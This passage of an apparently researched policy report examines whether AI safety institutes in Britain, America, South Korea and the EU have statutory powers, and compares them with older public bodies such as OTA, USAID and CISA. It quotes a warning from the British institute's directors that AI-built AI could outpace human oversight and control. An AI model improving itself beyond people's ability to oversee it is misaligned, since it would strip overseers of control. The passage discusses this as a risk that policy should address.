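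Ministers were more cautious. On 23 September, the day before the Politico story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Narayan denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week, and referred Byrne to his own article for the Times. He said the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to change and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left room for a law on access but did not promise one.

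The end of the dispute gave ministers a chance to be bolder. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. The next day, Narayan gave a speech on AI security at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

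Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Its first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how they worked with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials.

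### The committee's ten gaps

The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its 11 members belonged to Labour, the Prime Minister's party. The committee praised the institute's "invaluable work", but warned that it depended on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff. Such cooperation did not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

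The MPs found ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The table lists them beside the plans the Prime Minister's Office announced 12 days later.

| Gap identified by the committee | What the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion |
| Statutory powers for model access | No power; an offer to evaluate companies' models |
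| Independent verification of safety claims | A proposed international principle that independent experts can check developers |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A proposed international principle that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| Evidence of safety before release | No specific measure |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A proposed international principle of quick reporting; a bill covers serious cyberattacks on essential services |
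| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No specific measure |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A proposed international principle of keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | No specific measure |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No specific measure |

None of the ten gaps concerns the institute's legal existence, its budget or its independence from ministers. In 2024 and 2025 Labour promised both a permanent remit for the institute and rules for companies. By the end of 2026 the committee was concentrating on the rules. The September dispute helps explain the change, since the institute had plenty of money and strong political support when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

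The committee thought no single law would be enough. It said five kinds of action might be needed together:

- legislation and regulation aimed at known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

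It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. A general duty to prevent harm would suit a fast-changing technology better than a fixed list of tests, because developers would have to deal with new dangers as they appeared. The duty would also be vaguer, and someone would have to decide whether a company had done enough.

The report's summary does not specify who that would be. It describes the institute as "not a regulator" and says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Either a separate regulator advised by the institute or a minister deciding personally would fit this description.

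The committee recognised the limits of domestic law. Chinese developers were releasing more models with open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot then recall, and British organisations might adopt them widely because they are cheap. A duty to submit models before release would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese laboratory with no British business. The institute needs no permission to test such a model after release, but by then it can only warn people. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, for 2027, and the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could use the year to secure a global convention.

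### The directors' letter and the Prime Minister's evidence

On 29 November the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI development. The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons select committees. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

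The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. How far this would go was "highly uncertain", but it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

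The passages Burnham read describe a danger but contain no call for a law. They still matter to the argument about access, because if companies use their most capable models internally to build the next ones, a dangerous system may be in use long before anyone offers it for sale. A law that required testing only before release would come too late for such a system. The committee's list is better on this point because it also covers training, internal use and containment.

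Burnham asked the institute to publish its directors' letter, whose warning supported what he wanted to say about AI. A prime minister who disliked such a letter could keep it private unless a statute gave the institute a right to publish. The American institute also had no legal right to decide for itself what to publish, and in June the White House had told it to pause its public reports.

Burnham told the MPs that people had to remain in control of AI, and offered four principles to start an international conversation. Developers should be able to control their systems and intervene when something goes wrong. They should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check the developers' work, and might be "embedded within the AI labs". Finally, countries should seek the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models from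 people who would misuse them.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would require American companies to admit such experts. Burnham did not say what would happen if a company refused.

He also said the matter was urgent domestically because the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These reports depend on organisations noticing that an attacker used AI and choosing to report it, so the increase may partly reflect greater awareness.

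Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, and complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI in safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. His reply was encouraging but included no promise from any company to submit its models.

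### What the government had committed to by December 2026

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the government's plans on the day of the hearing. Burnham would create and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. He would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact", based on his four principles. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and share its expertise with other countries.

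The Budget had also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not say how much the institute would get, and no statute guaranteed it a share.

The only law the government promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill sets tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also planned an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover its own services. The measures would help Britain withstand an attack by an AI system, but the government announced no requirement for developers to let the institute test such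 a system first.

On access, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He had spoken on 28 November to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The announcement did not include a frontier AI bill, a power to demand a model or stop its release, or a plan for a regulator. It also did not mention the January 2025 promise to make the institute a statutory body.

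## South Korea and the European Union, where the law was passed

South Korea and the European Union each have a public body for AI safety that is named in law. In December 2026, the American and British institutes still were not. In both South Korea and the EU, officials set up the body first, and lawmakers gave it a legal basis within months. The EU law is much stronger. It gives the European Commission compulsory powers over AI developers, which the Commission is expected to use through its AI Office, while the Korean law allows a minister to run a research institute.

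### A Korean institute that came before its law

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. It followed from the summit Seoul hosted that May, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that officials had studied the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. They put their own inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body, much as the American institute sits inside NIST. The Korean institute was to have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology.

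The law took much longer. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces it to a government strategy of December 2019. A first bill lapsed with the outgoing National Assembly in 2024, after objections from civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission. A committee of the new Assembly merged 19 further bills into one on 26 November that year, the day before the institute opened. The Assembly approved this bill, the AI Basic Act, a month later, after the chair of the judiciary committee urged members to pass it first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

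### What the Korean article requires, permits and funds

Published accounts disagree about whether Article 12 of the act establishes the institute or only permits it. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, says the article "establishes" the institute. *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a more detailed summary on Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, says the science minister "may establish" it.

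The second reading is more convincing, because the Vietnamese summary goes through the act provision by provision and distinguishes what the minister must do from what the minister may do, using "shall", for example, for the duty to draw up a national AI plan every three years. On this reading, the law permits the institute but does not require it, so a minister could close it without breaking the act. The US Senate bill of 2024 would have given the American institute a firmer legal basis, because it used "shall".

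The article gives the institute six kinds of work:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
- policy research;
- studying standards and methods for assessing safety;
- research on safety technology and its standardisation;
- international cooperation;
- support for the safe operation of AI systems.

The government "may" pay for this work, but the article specifies no amount. Another article requires the government to secure money for the AI industry in general, but it could do so without giving the institute any.

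Legal permission to create a body does not ensure that the government will create it. Article 11 says the minister "may" designate an AI Policy Center to help with plans and forecasts, but Lee (2026) found in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the government had still not set one up by July 2026. The same chapter of the act gives the same kind of permission for the safety institute, which exists because officials wanted it and had already opened it.

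The act also leaves the institute's operation to an enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules that the government writes (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). A later government could therefore change how the institute operates without the Assembly's approval.

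### Who holds the powers in Korea

The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at its launch that it was "not a regulatory agency", as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The act gives enforcement powers to the science ministry, not the institute. The ministry can demand data from companies, inspect their premises when it suspects a violation, and order them to correct or suspend what they are doing. The same minister enforces the act and operates the institute, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains, so the institute is not legally independent of the minister.

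Developers must ensure the safety of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to suspend a service would matter far more, but the ministry might be slow to issue one. Park writes that the South Korean government weighed the views of American technology companies carefully because of the alliance with Washington, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for access to their technology.

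ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems after companies deploy them and publish its findings. Judging by the proposal, the article does not clearly authorise such tests now, although the institute can study methods for them and can presumably test a model if its developer agrees. Evaluation after deployment would come too late for a model that causes harm during development, as several did in the summer of 2026.

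The act's confidentiality rule may help an institute that tests models voluntarily. Anyone who leaks a company's confidential information learned through duties under the act faces up to three years in prison. If the penalty covers the institute's staff, developers have more reason to trust them with an unreleased model than if the staff had only promised discretion.

### The European AI Office and its two legal bases

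The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by itself, through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency, and comes under that department's yearly management plan, as Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office* (2024) noted. At that point its legal status was roughly that of the British institute, a unit inside a department that the executive could reorganise at will.

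The European Parliament and the member states' governments changed this a few months later when they adopted the AI Act. The act assigns tasks to the Office by name, but defines it as a function of the Commission and gives the main powers to the Commission. The Commission must entrust the Office with the work on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. The Commission could still rename the Office, move it or split it up, but it could not lawfully stop supervising the developers of these models unless Parliament and the governments agreed to change the act.

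For those developers, the act sets out a sequence of measures that runs from questions to fines:

1. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
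3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

The last point is the biggest difference from the American and British institutes, which a developer can turn away without penalty. It also resembles Peter Kyle's 2024 promise of a British law that would make voluntary testing agreements binding.

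Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The news site Forkast reports that the Office has sent developers requests for information about safety and security, and about copyright and transparency. That would put it at the first step of the sequence. There seems to be no public record yet of a compulsory evaluation or a fine under these provisions.

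The act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a model, and its powers are aimed at models that developers put on the EU market. Britain had no such law, yet its institute was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Commission's powers had not begun when the first Mythos models appeared. But even now, a developer that offered a model only to American customers could argue strongly that the act did not apply.

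### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Park connects the package to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness and to American criticism of EU rules at the Paris summit in February 2025. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

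The proposal would have given the Office more work. A summary from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, says it would centralise oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models. Under the original act, national authorities would have supervised most of these systems. Central oversight makes sense when one company builds both the model and the product, because a single team can then examine both. But the Office was already short of people who could test frontier models, and each product it took on would occupy some of them.

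### Staff against targets

The Commission has published enough about the Office's staff to compare promises with results.

| Date | Staff reported | Staff promised or planned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | None; the Office did not yet exist | 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Not yet at work | More than 140 when it started in June |
| 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of the year |
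| 2026, after the first Mythos model | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | |
| August 2026 | 71 in the safety and compliance units together | About 40 more posts in those units during 2027 |

The Office thus took until 2025 or 2026 to reach the staff of more than 140 announced for its first day (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If the Commission had filled all 35 posts it planned that year, the total would have passed 160. But in 2026 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She was answering a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity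 to enforce its rules.

Total headcount also overstates the Office's ability to test models. Its European Commission web page lists six units, including one for robotics and research excellence, and a workforce that includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The European Business Review complained that the staff promised for the AI Act were spread across other work, such as international coordination. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which implies roughly 20 to 40 technical people.

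The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers before the AI Office opened, and by mid-2026 it and the American institute had each completed dozens of evaluations without a statute of their own. Technical capacity therefore did not require a legal basis, and the AI Office did not build that capacity quickly despite having one.

The European law may still be helping, though slowly. The Commission's legal duty to supervise frontier developers gave it a reason to hire staff and let members of Parliament ask whether it had enough. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes the 40 or so posts planned for 2027 as a response to the Office's growing enforcement work. EU Careers (2026) advertised for technology specialists to build benchmarks, evaluate general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the act. An institute without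 legal duties can lose such posts in a budget round without any law going unenforced.

There is less evidence of growth in Korea. Eight ETRI employees were working at the institute when it opened, with plans for 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Asia Business Daily reported concern at the time that this was too few. There seem to be no public figures for the institute's current staff, its budget or the number of models it has evaluated. According to ITIF, the government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before, but the act did not entitle the institute to any of it.

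### How the two bodies score

| Part of a statutory basis | Korean institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence and duties | Weak: the minister may run it, and its tasks are optional | Strong for the duties, which the Commission must carry out; weaker for the Office as an organisation |
| Money and staff | Weak: the government may fund it | Weak: no protected budget or staff, and it depends on its department's plan |
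| Independence | None from the science minister | None from the Commission |
| Powers over companies | None; the ministry holds modest ones | Strong, but the Commission holds them |

The Office scores far higher than the Korean institute, almost entirely because of its duties and the powers that support them. Neither law protects testing staff from those who direct them. This matters in the EU because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and most of the developers it might fine are American. A commissioner who wanted to avoid friction in trade talks could delay an evaluation, and the Office's staff would have no legal basis for insisting that it go ahead.

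### How far these cases can be compared with Britain and America

No government hostile to either body has yet come to power. South Korea changed president in 2025, when Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed Yoon Suk Yeol's impeachment. The institute, which had opened under Yoon, survived, but both main parties had supported the AI Basic Act and the new government wanted to spend more on AI, so the institute's legal basis was barely tested. The European Commission has had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, since before the Office existed.

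The two laws have faced more political pressure than the bodies have. Park argues that the Korean ministry used its decree and guidelines to narrow the act's protection from everyone an AI system might affect to the users of AI products, without asking the Assembly to amend the act. Park has campaigned for a different kind of law and is not neutral, but the example shows how much a ministry can alter a new statute through the rules beneath it. In the EU, lawmakers amended the law to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect, but let the powers over general-purpose models begin on time.

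That is modest evidence that powers written into law can survive when political attitudes change, although it comes from only four months of enforcement. Korea's ministry can start imposing fines in January 2027 unless it extends the grace period.

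## What happened to older public bodies that had a statute

No hostile government has yet tested the Korean or European law, but several older public bodies with statutes have faced hostile presidents, ministers or legislatures. A body survives legally as long as its founding law stays in force, but it keeps its capacity only if it also has the staff, money and information its work requires. In three American cases, the founding law stayed in force while the body lost at least a third of its staff.

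### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members did not want to depend on the president's agencies for technical advice. The office produced about 750 assessments and other papers in just over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. From 1985 Congress limited it to 143 employees, so it relied heavily on contractors.

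The founding act protected the Office of Technology Assessment from presidents but not from Congress. The office belonged to Congress, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, appointed its director for up to six years. Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 promising to shrink government, and that year they ended the office's funding, which had been $21.3 million in its last full budget. Congress provided another $3.6 million for an "orderly closure", and the money ran out in February 1996.

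Congress did not repeal the founding act, but an authorization alone gave nobody good grounds to sue for the money.

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, acknowledged the office's "invaluable service" but said that other agencies could do the same work. Other critics complained that its reports could take 18 months or more and arrived after members had made their decisions. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles in a report. Three analysts chosen by the director to review the report advised him not to withdraw it, but the conservative Heritage Foundation called them unsympathetic to missile defence. An office that assesses technology will sometimes tell powerful people that their project won't work, and this office's statute did not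 protect it when Republicans gained control of its budget.

All the office's staff lost their jobs, and Congress took a long time to replace their expertise. From 2002 Congress asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do technology assessments, but the GAO produced only 16 by 2019. That year, 24 years after Congress stopped funding the old office, the GAO set up a new science and technology office and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140, close to the old office's limit of 143 employees.

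Because the 1972 act was still in force, Congress could have reopened the original office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out.

### USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main foreign aid agency, began much as the American AI institute did. President Kennedy ordered its creation in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law only in 1998. After that, the Congressional Research Service advised, a president could not abolish, move or consolidate the agency without authorization from Congress. A temporary power to reorganise it expired in 1999. KFF's *What is happening to USAID?* noted that Congress's spending law for fiscal year 2024 also required officials to notify and consult Congress before changing the agency.

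The legal protection had gaps. The 1998 act put USAID's head under the "direct authority" of the Secretary of State, and some of the agency's functions came from presidential delegation rather than from Congress. According to Just Security's *Can President Dissolve USAID by Executive Order*, the executive could probably take those functions back on its own, but dissolving the whole agency would require legislation.

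The administration dismantled the agency without any such legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025) describes how it happened:

1. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid.
2. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes.
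3. On 28 March the agency's staff received notice that most of them would lose their jobs by 1 July and the rest by 2 September.
4. On 1 July USAID stopped providing foreign aid, and the State Department took over the programmes that remained.

A federal judge in Maryland ruled on 18 March that the dismantling of USAID probably violated the Constitution. His order restrained Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, but not Rubio. Ten days later the State Department announced that it was closing the agency, as Steakin and Bruggeman reported in *After months of cuts, State Department says it's officially shuttering USAID* (2025). An appeals court suspended the judge's order within hours of the announcement.

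Congress did not defend its own law on USAID. Some members introduced bills to abolish the agency, and others introduced a bill to ban spending on its abolition. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $7.9 billion of foreign affairs funding, most of it for programmes that USAID ran. A later compromise bill provided $50 billion for foreign aid in fiscal year 2026, but Devex's *Congress has finally entered the foreign aid chat* noted that the deal reflected some of the past year's changes.

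USAID had more than 10,000 workers in 2023. The State Department planned to hire 718 people to take over its work, more than half of them local employees abroad. By September 2025 it was unclear how many of these jobs the department had filled, or whether any had gone to former USAID staff. USAID's inspector general had warned Congress in May about the loss of specialised expertise.

USAID was winding up its work in 2026 even though the section of the US Code that establishes it was still in force that April (PolicyRisk, *Status of AID*, 2026). In May, the agency told Congress that it had up to $19.2 billion to spend on closing out its aid awards (Miolene, *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of $19.2 Billion USAID Funds*, 2026).

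### CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the government's civilian networks and helps protect essential services such as power and water. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* traces the agency to a 2018 act. A president therefore cannot lawfully abolish CISA without Congress, but the act sets no minimum number of staff.

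The second Trump administration kept the agency but cut its workforce. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, had left by early June 2025, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that about 774 employees accepted buyouts that year, some by retiring early. Most of the departures were therefore legally voluntary, which makes them hard for a court to reverse.

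The agency also dismissed probationary workers, including members of the red team that attacks networks to find weaknesses. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland ordered several departments, including CISA's parent department, to reinstate such workers. CISA put the returning staff on paid leave, and an appeals court suspended the order in April. The lawsuit was about the rules for mass layoffs and did not rely on the 2018 act.

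Officials have disagreed about whether the cuts did any harm. In January 2026 the agency's acting director told a House committee, "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In June Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told the same committee that the agency needed 2,800 people. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said it had shrunk from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200 by November, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). Walkinshaw is a critic of the administration, but his figures fit Axios's earlier reports.

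Congress responded slowly. In August 2026 Walkinshaw and other Democrats asked the GAO to examine the cuts. They complained that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware, was among those who had left. In September, more than a year after the main wave of departures, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would order a full assessment of the agency's workforce, according to Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

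CISA has begun to recruit again. In the spring of 2026 it planned to hire more than 300 people, but in September about 250 candidates were still awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Trump's budget for 2027 proposed cutting up to 766 of the agency's full-time jobs (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) put the possible layoffs at 900. Trump's June order on AI had also given CISA's head a leading role in classified testing of frontier models, so the agency had more work to do with about two-thirds of its former staff.

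| Body | What its statute prevented | How it lost capacity | Staff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Control by the president | Congress ended its funding in 1995 | All |
| USAID | Abolition or merger without Congress | An aid freeze, cancelled programmes and mass layoffs in 2025 | Nearly all of more than 10,000 |
| CISA | Abolition without Congress | Buyouts and layoffs, mostly in 2025 | About a third of nearly 3,400 |

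### What a British majority can undo

British statutes are easier to repeal, because a government usually has a majority in the House of Commons. The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 planned to abolish 192 public bodies. Some had statutes, so Parliament passed the Public Bodies Act in 2011 to speed up the closures.

The act listed statutory bodies that ministers could abolish, merge or reorganise by order. Both Houses had to approve each order, but they could not amend it and spent much less time on it than on a bill. Ministers first had to consult and judge that the change would make public functions more efficient, effective, economical or accountable. In 2013 they abolished by order the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which oversaw the tribunals that hear disputes between citizens and the state.

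The act itself abolished eight regional development agencies, which a Labour government had created by statute to promote local economies. They stopped operating in March 2012 and legally ceased to exist that July.

Ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which audited local councils. They needed a separate act to do so, and the commission did not close until March 2015. It had already transferred its own auditors to private firms in 2012.

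Opposition in the House of Lords saved some bodies. The government dropped its plan for a reserve list of about 150 more bodies that it could later make eligible for abolition, and the Youth Justice Board, which oversees the youth justice system in England and Wales, also survived. A statute gave a body's defenders a debate and a vote, whereas a minister could close the British AI institute without either. Parliament can also write a delay into a founding act, as it did when it barred ministers from dissolving the Advanced Research and Invention Agency for ten years.

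A government can also keep a body and take away some of its work. In 2010 ministers considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, which had been independent enough to refuse to support ministers' claims about organic food. According to *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014), ministers kept the agency but moved food labelling and authenticity to their own departments. The National Audit Office later linked those changes to the discovery of horse meat in ready meals sold as beef.

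### How long agencies last

These cases could be unusual, so larger samples are useful. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis studied 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using a government manual that records when agencies ended. He found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although the article gives the figure as 62%. Herbert Kaufman's earlier study found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but its sample left out many short-lived ones.

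Lewis estimated each agency's hazard rate, the chance that it would end in a given year if it had lasted until then. Creation by statute had a coefficient of −0.73 in his model, which multiplies the hazard rate by e<sup>−0.73</sup>, or about 0.48. Agencies that Congress had created by statute therefore ended at about half the rate of those created by executive action, after he allowed for size, war, unemployment and other factors.

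The hazard rate also rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. The American AI institute, which had no statute, faced both conditions in January 2025.

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) used almost the same data to estimate how much particular kinds of insulation from the president add to the effect of a statute.

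| Feature | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for creation by executive action |
| Budget outside the White House's normal review | About 60%, against 20% for other agencies |
| Fixed terms for leaders | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | More than twice as high as without them |

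The evidence on fixed terms is the weakest of the four, since the result only just passed a lenient statistical test. None of the bills to codify the American AI institute would have given it fixed terms, party limits or an exemption from budget review. The Office of Technology Assessment had this exemption because it belonged to Congress. The exemption protected it from presidents, but Congress closed the office.

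Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty applied similar methods to 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. Non-ministerial departments and executive public bodies, the types with the most staff and independence, ended at about 54% of the rate of advisory bodies. Regulators ended at about half the rate of bodies that represented groups such as consumers. Bodies set up to provide expertise also seemed to last longer, but that result was weaker.

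A change in the government's political position since a body's creation made almost no difference to whether the body was closed. Greasley and Hanretty had expected a large effect, because a new British majority faces so few obstacles to closing a body. They suggest that parties may hold back for fear that their opponents will later close bodies they created, or that British bodies adapt enough to new ministers to avoid closure. The second explanation fits the British AI institute, which accepted a new name and a narrower mission in 2025.

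Greasley and Hanretty compared types of public body, but did not compare bodies that had a statute with those that did not. Non-ministerial departments are based on legislation, but some executive bodies are not, so the size and functions of these two types may have had more to do with how long they lasted than any act of Parliament did.

### Why the numbers do not settle the question

Lewis's figures do not prove that a statute makes an agency last, because Congress chooses which agencies get one. It is more likely to legislate for an agency with broad support, which would help the agency survive anyway. Presidents often use executive orders for projects that Congress would not have approved. Some of the difference in survival between the two groups may therefore come from political support rather than the law.

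Lewis tried to correct for this by controlling for what each agency did, whether it was temporary, and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. The results held. He acknowledged that the ideal measure would be an agency's support from the groups it served, but he had no data on that. The bias could also run the other way. Congress tends to insulate an agency when it expects a president to oppose it, so insulated agencies may face more danger than others and still last longer.

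The same problem affects any prediction about the AI institute. Congress failed to pass a law for the institute in 2024. If it does pass one, it will probably be because more members value the institute, and those members would also be more likely to defend its budget.

The data also fit the two AI institutes poorly. Lewis left out research institutions, advisory commissions and offices too small for the government manual. Greasley and Hanretty included only bodies with some independence from ministers. Both studies would therefore leave out most small testing teams inside a department or agency.

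The US agencies in the data also operated under political norms different from today's. Since January 2025, Trump has dismissed officials of independent agencies without alleging that they were inefficient, neglectful or corrupt, as Democracy Journal's *A Test of Executive Power* describes. Fixed terms may protect an agency less now than they did between 1946 and 1997.

Most importantly, the researchers counted organisations and did not measure what they could do. CISA would count as a survivor in Lewis's data despite losing a third of its staff. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) describes a similar weakness in smaller independent agencies, which it calls the "orphans" of an overburdened government. It recommends moving them into the executive branch, where they could join in presidential initiatives and get legal support from the Justice Department. A small AI institute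 with full independence might be safe from interference but have little influence or money.

### Why experts can leave before a court rules

A statute makes a public body harder to abolish and creates a duty that courts and committees can enforce. This is probably why the Trump administration never formally abolished USAID, and it may be one reason CISA still exists.

Officials can weaken a body without abolishing it by offering buyouts, freezing spending, leaving vacancies unfilled or putting people on leave. Some of these steps are lawful, and a court may take months to rule on the others. Many employees will leave before then because they have rent or mortgages to pay, and those with the most valuable skills can find other work fastest.

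A judge ruled against the dismantling of USAID 57 days after Trump paused foreign aid, but the ruling was in force for only ten days. USAID's staff received layoff notices 67 days after the pause. Even if the order had stood, the judge could have made officials restore jobs and email accounts but could not have made former staff return. A final victory years later might establish that the government broke the law without restoring any of the agency's expertise.

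The delay matters more for a body whose main asset is a few dozen or a few hundred specialists. A large benefits agency also relies on payment systems, local offices and written procedures, which remain when staff leave. An AI testing institute has some software and computing power, but much of its value comes from its researchers' judgement and developers' trust in them. Its staff design new tests for each generation of models, so old procedures soon go out of date.

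In a small team, specialised work often depends on very few people. CISA lost a third of its staff and still had more than 2,000 employees. The British AI institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, so losing a third of them would have meant losing about ten people, possibly including everyone who knew how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

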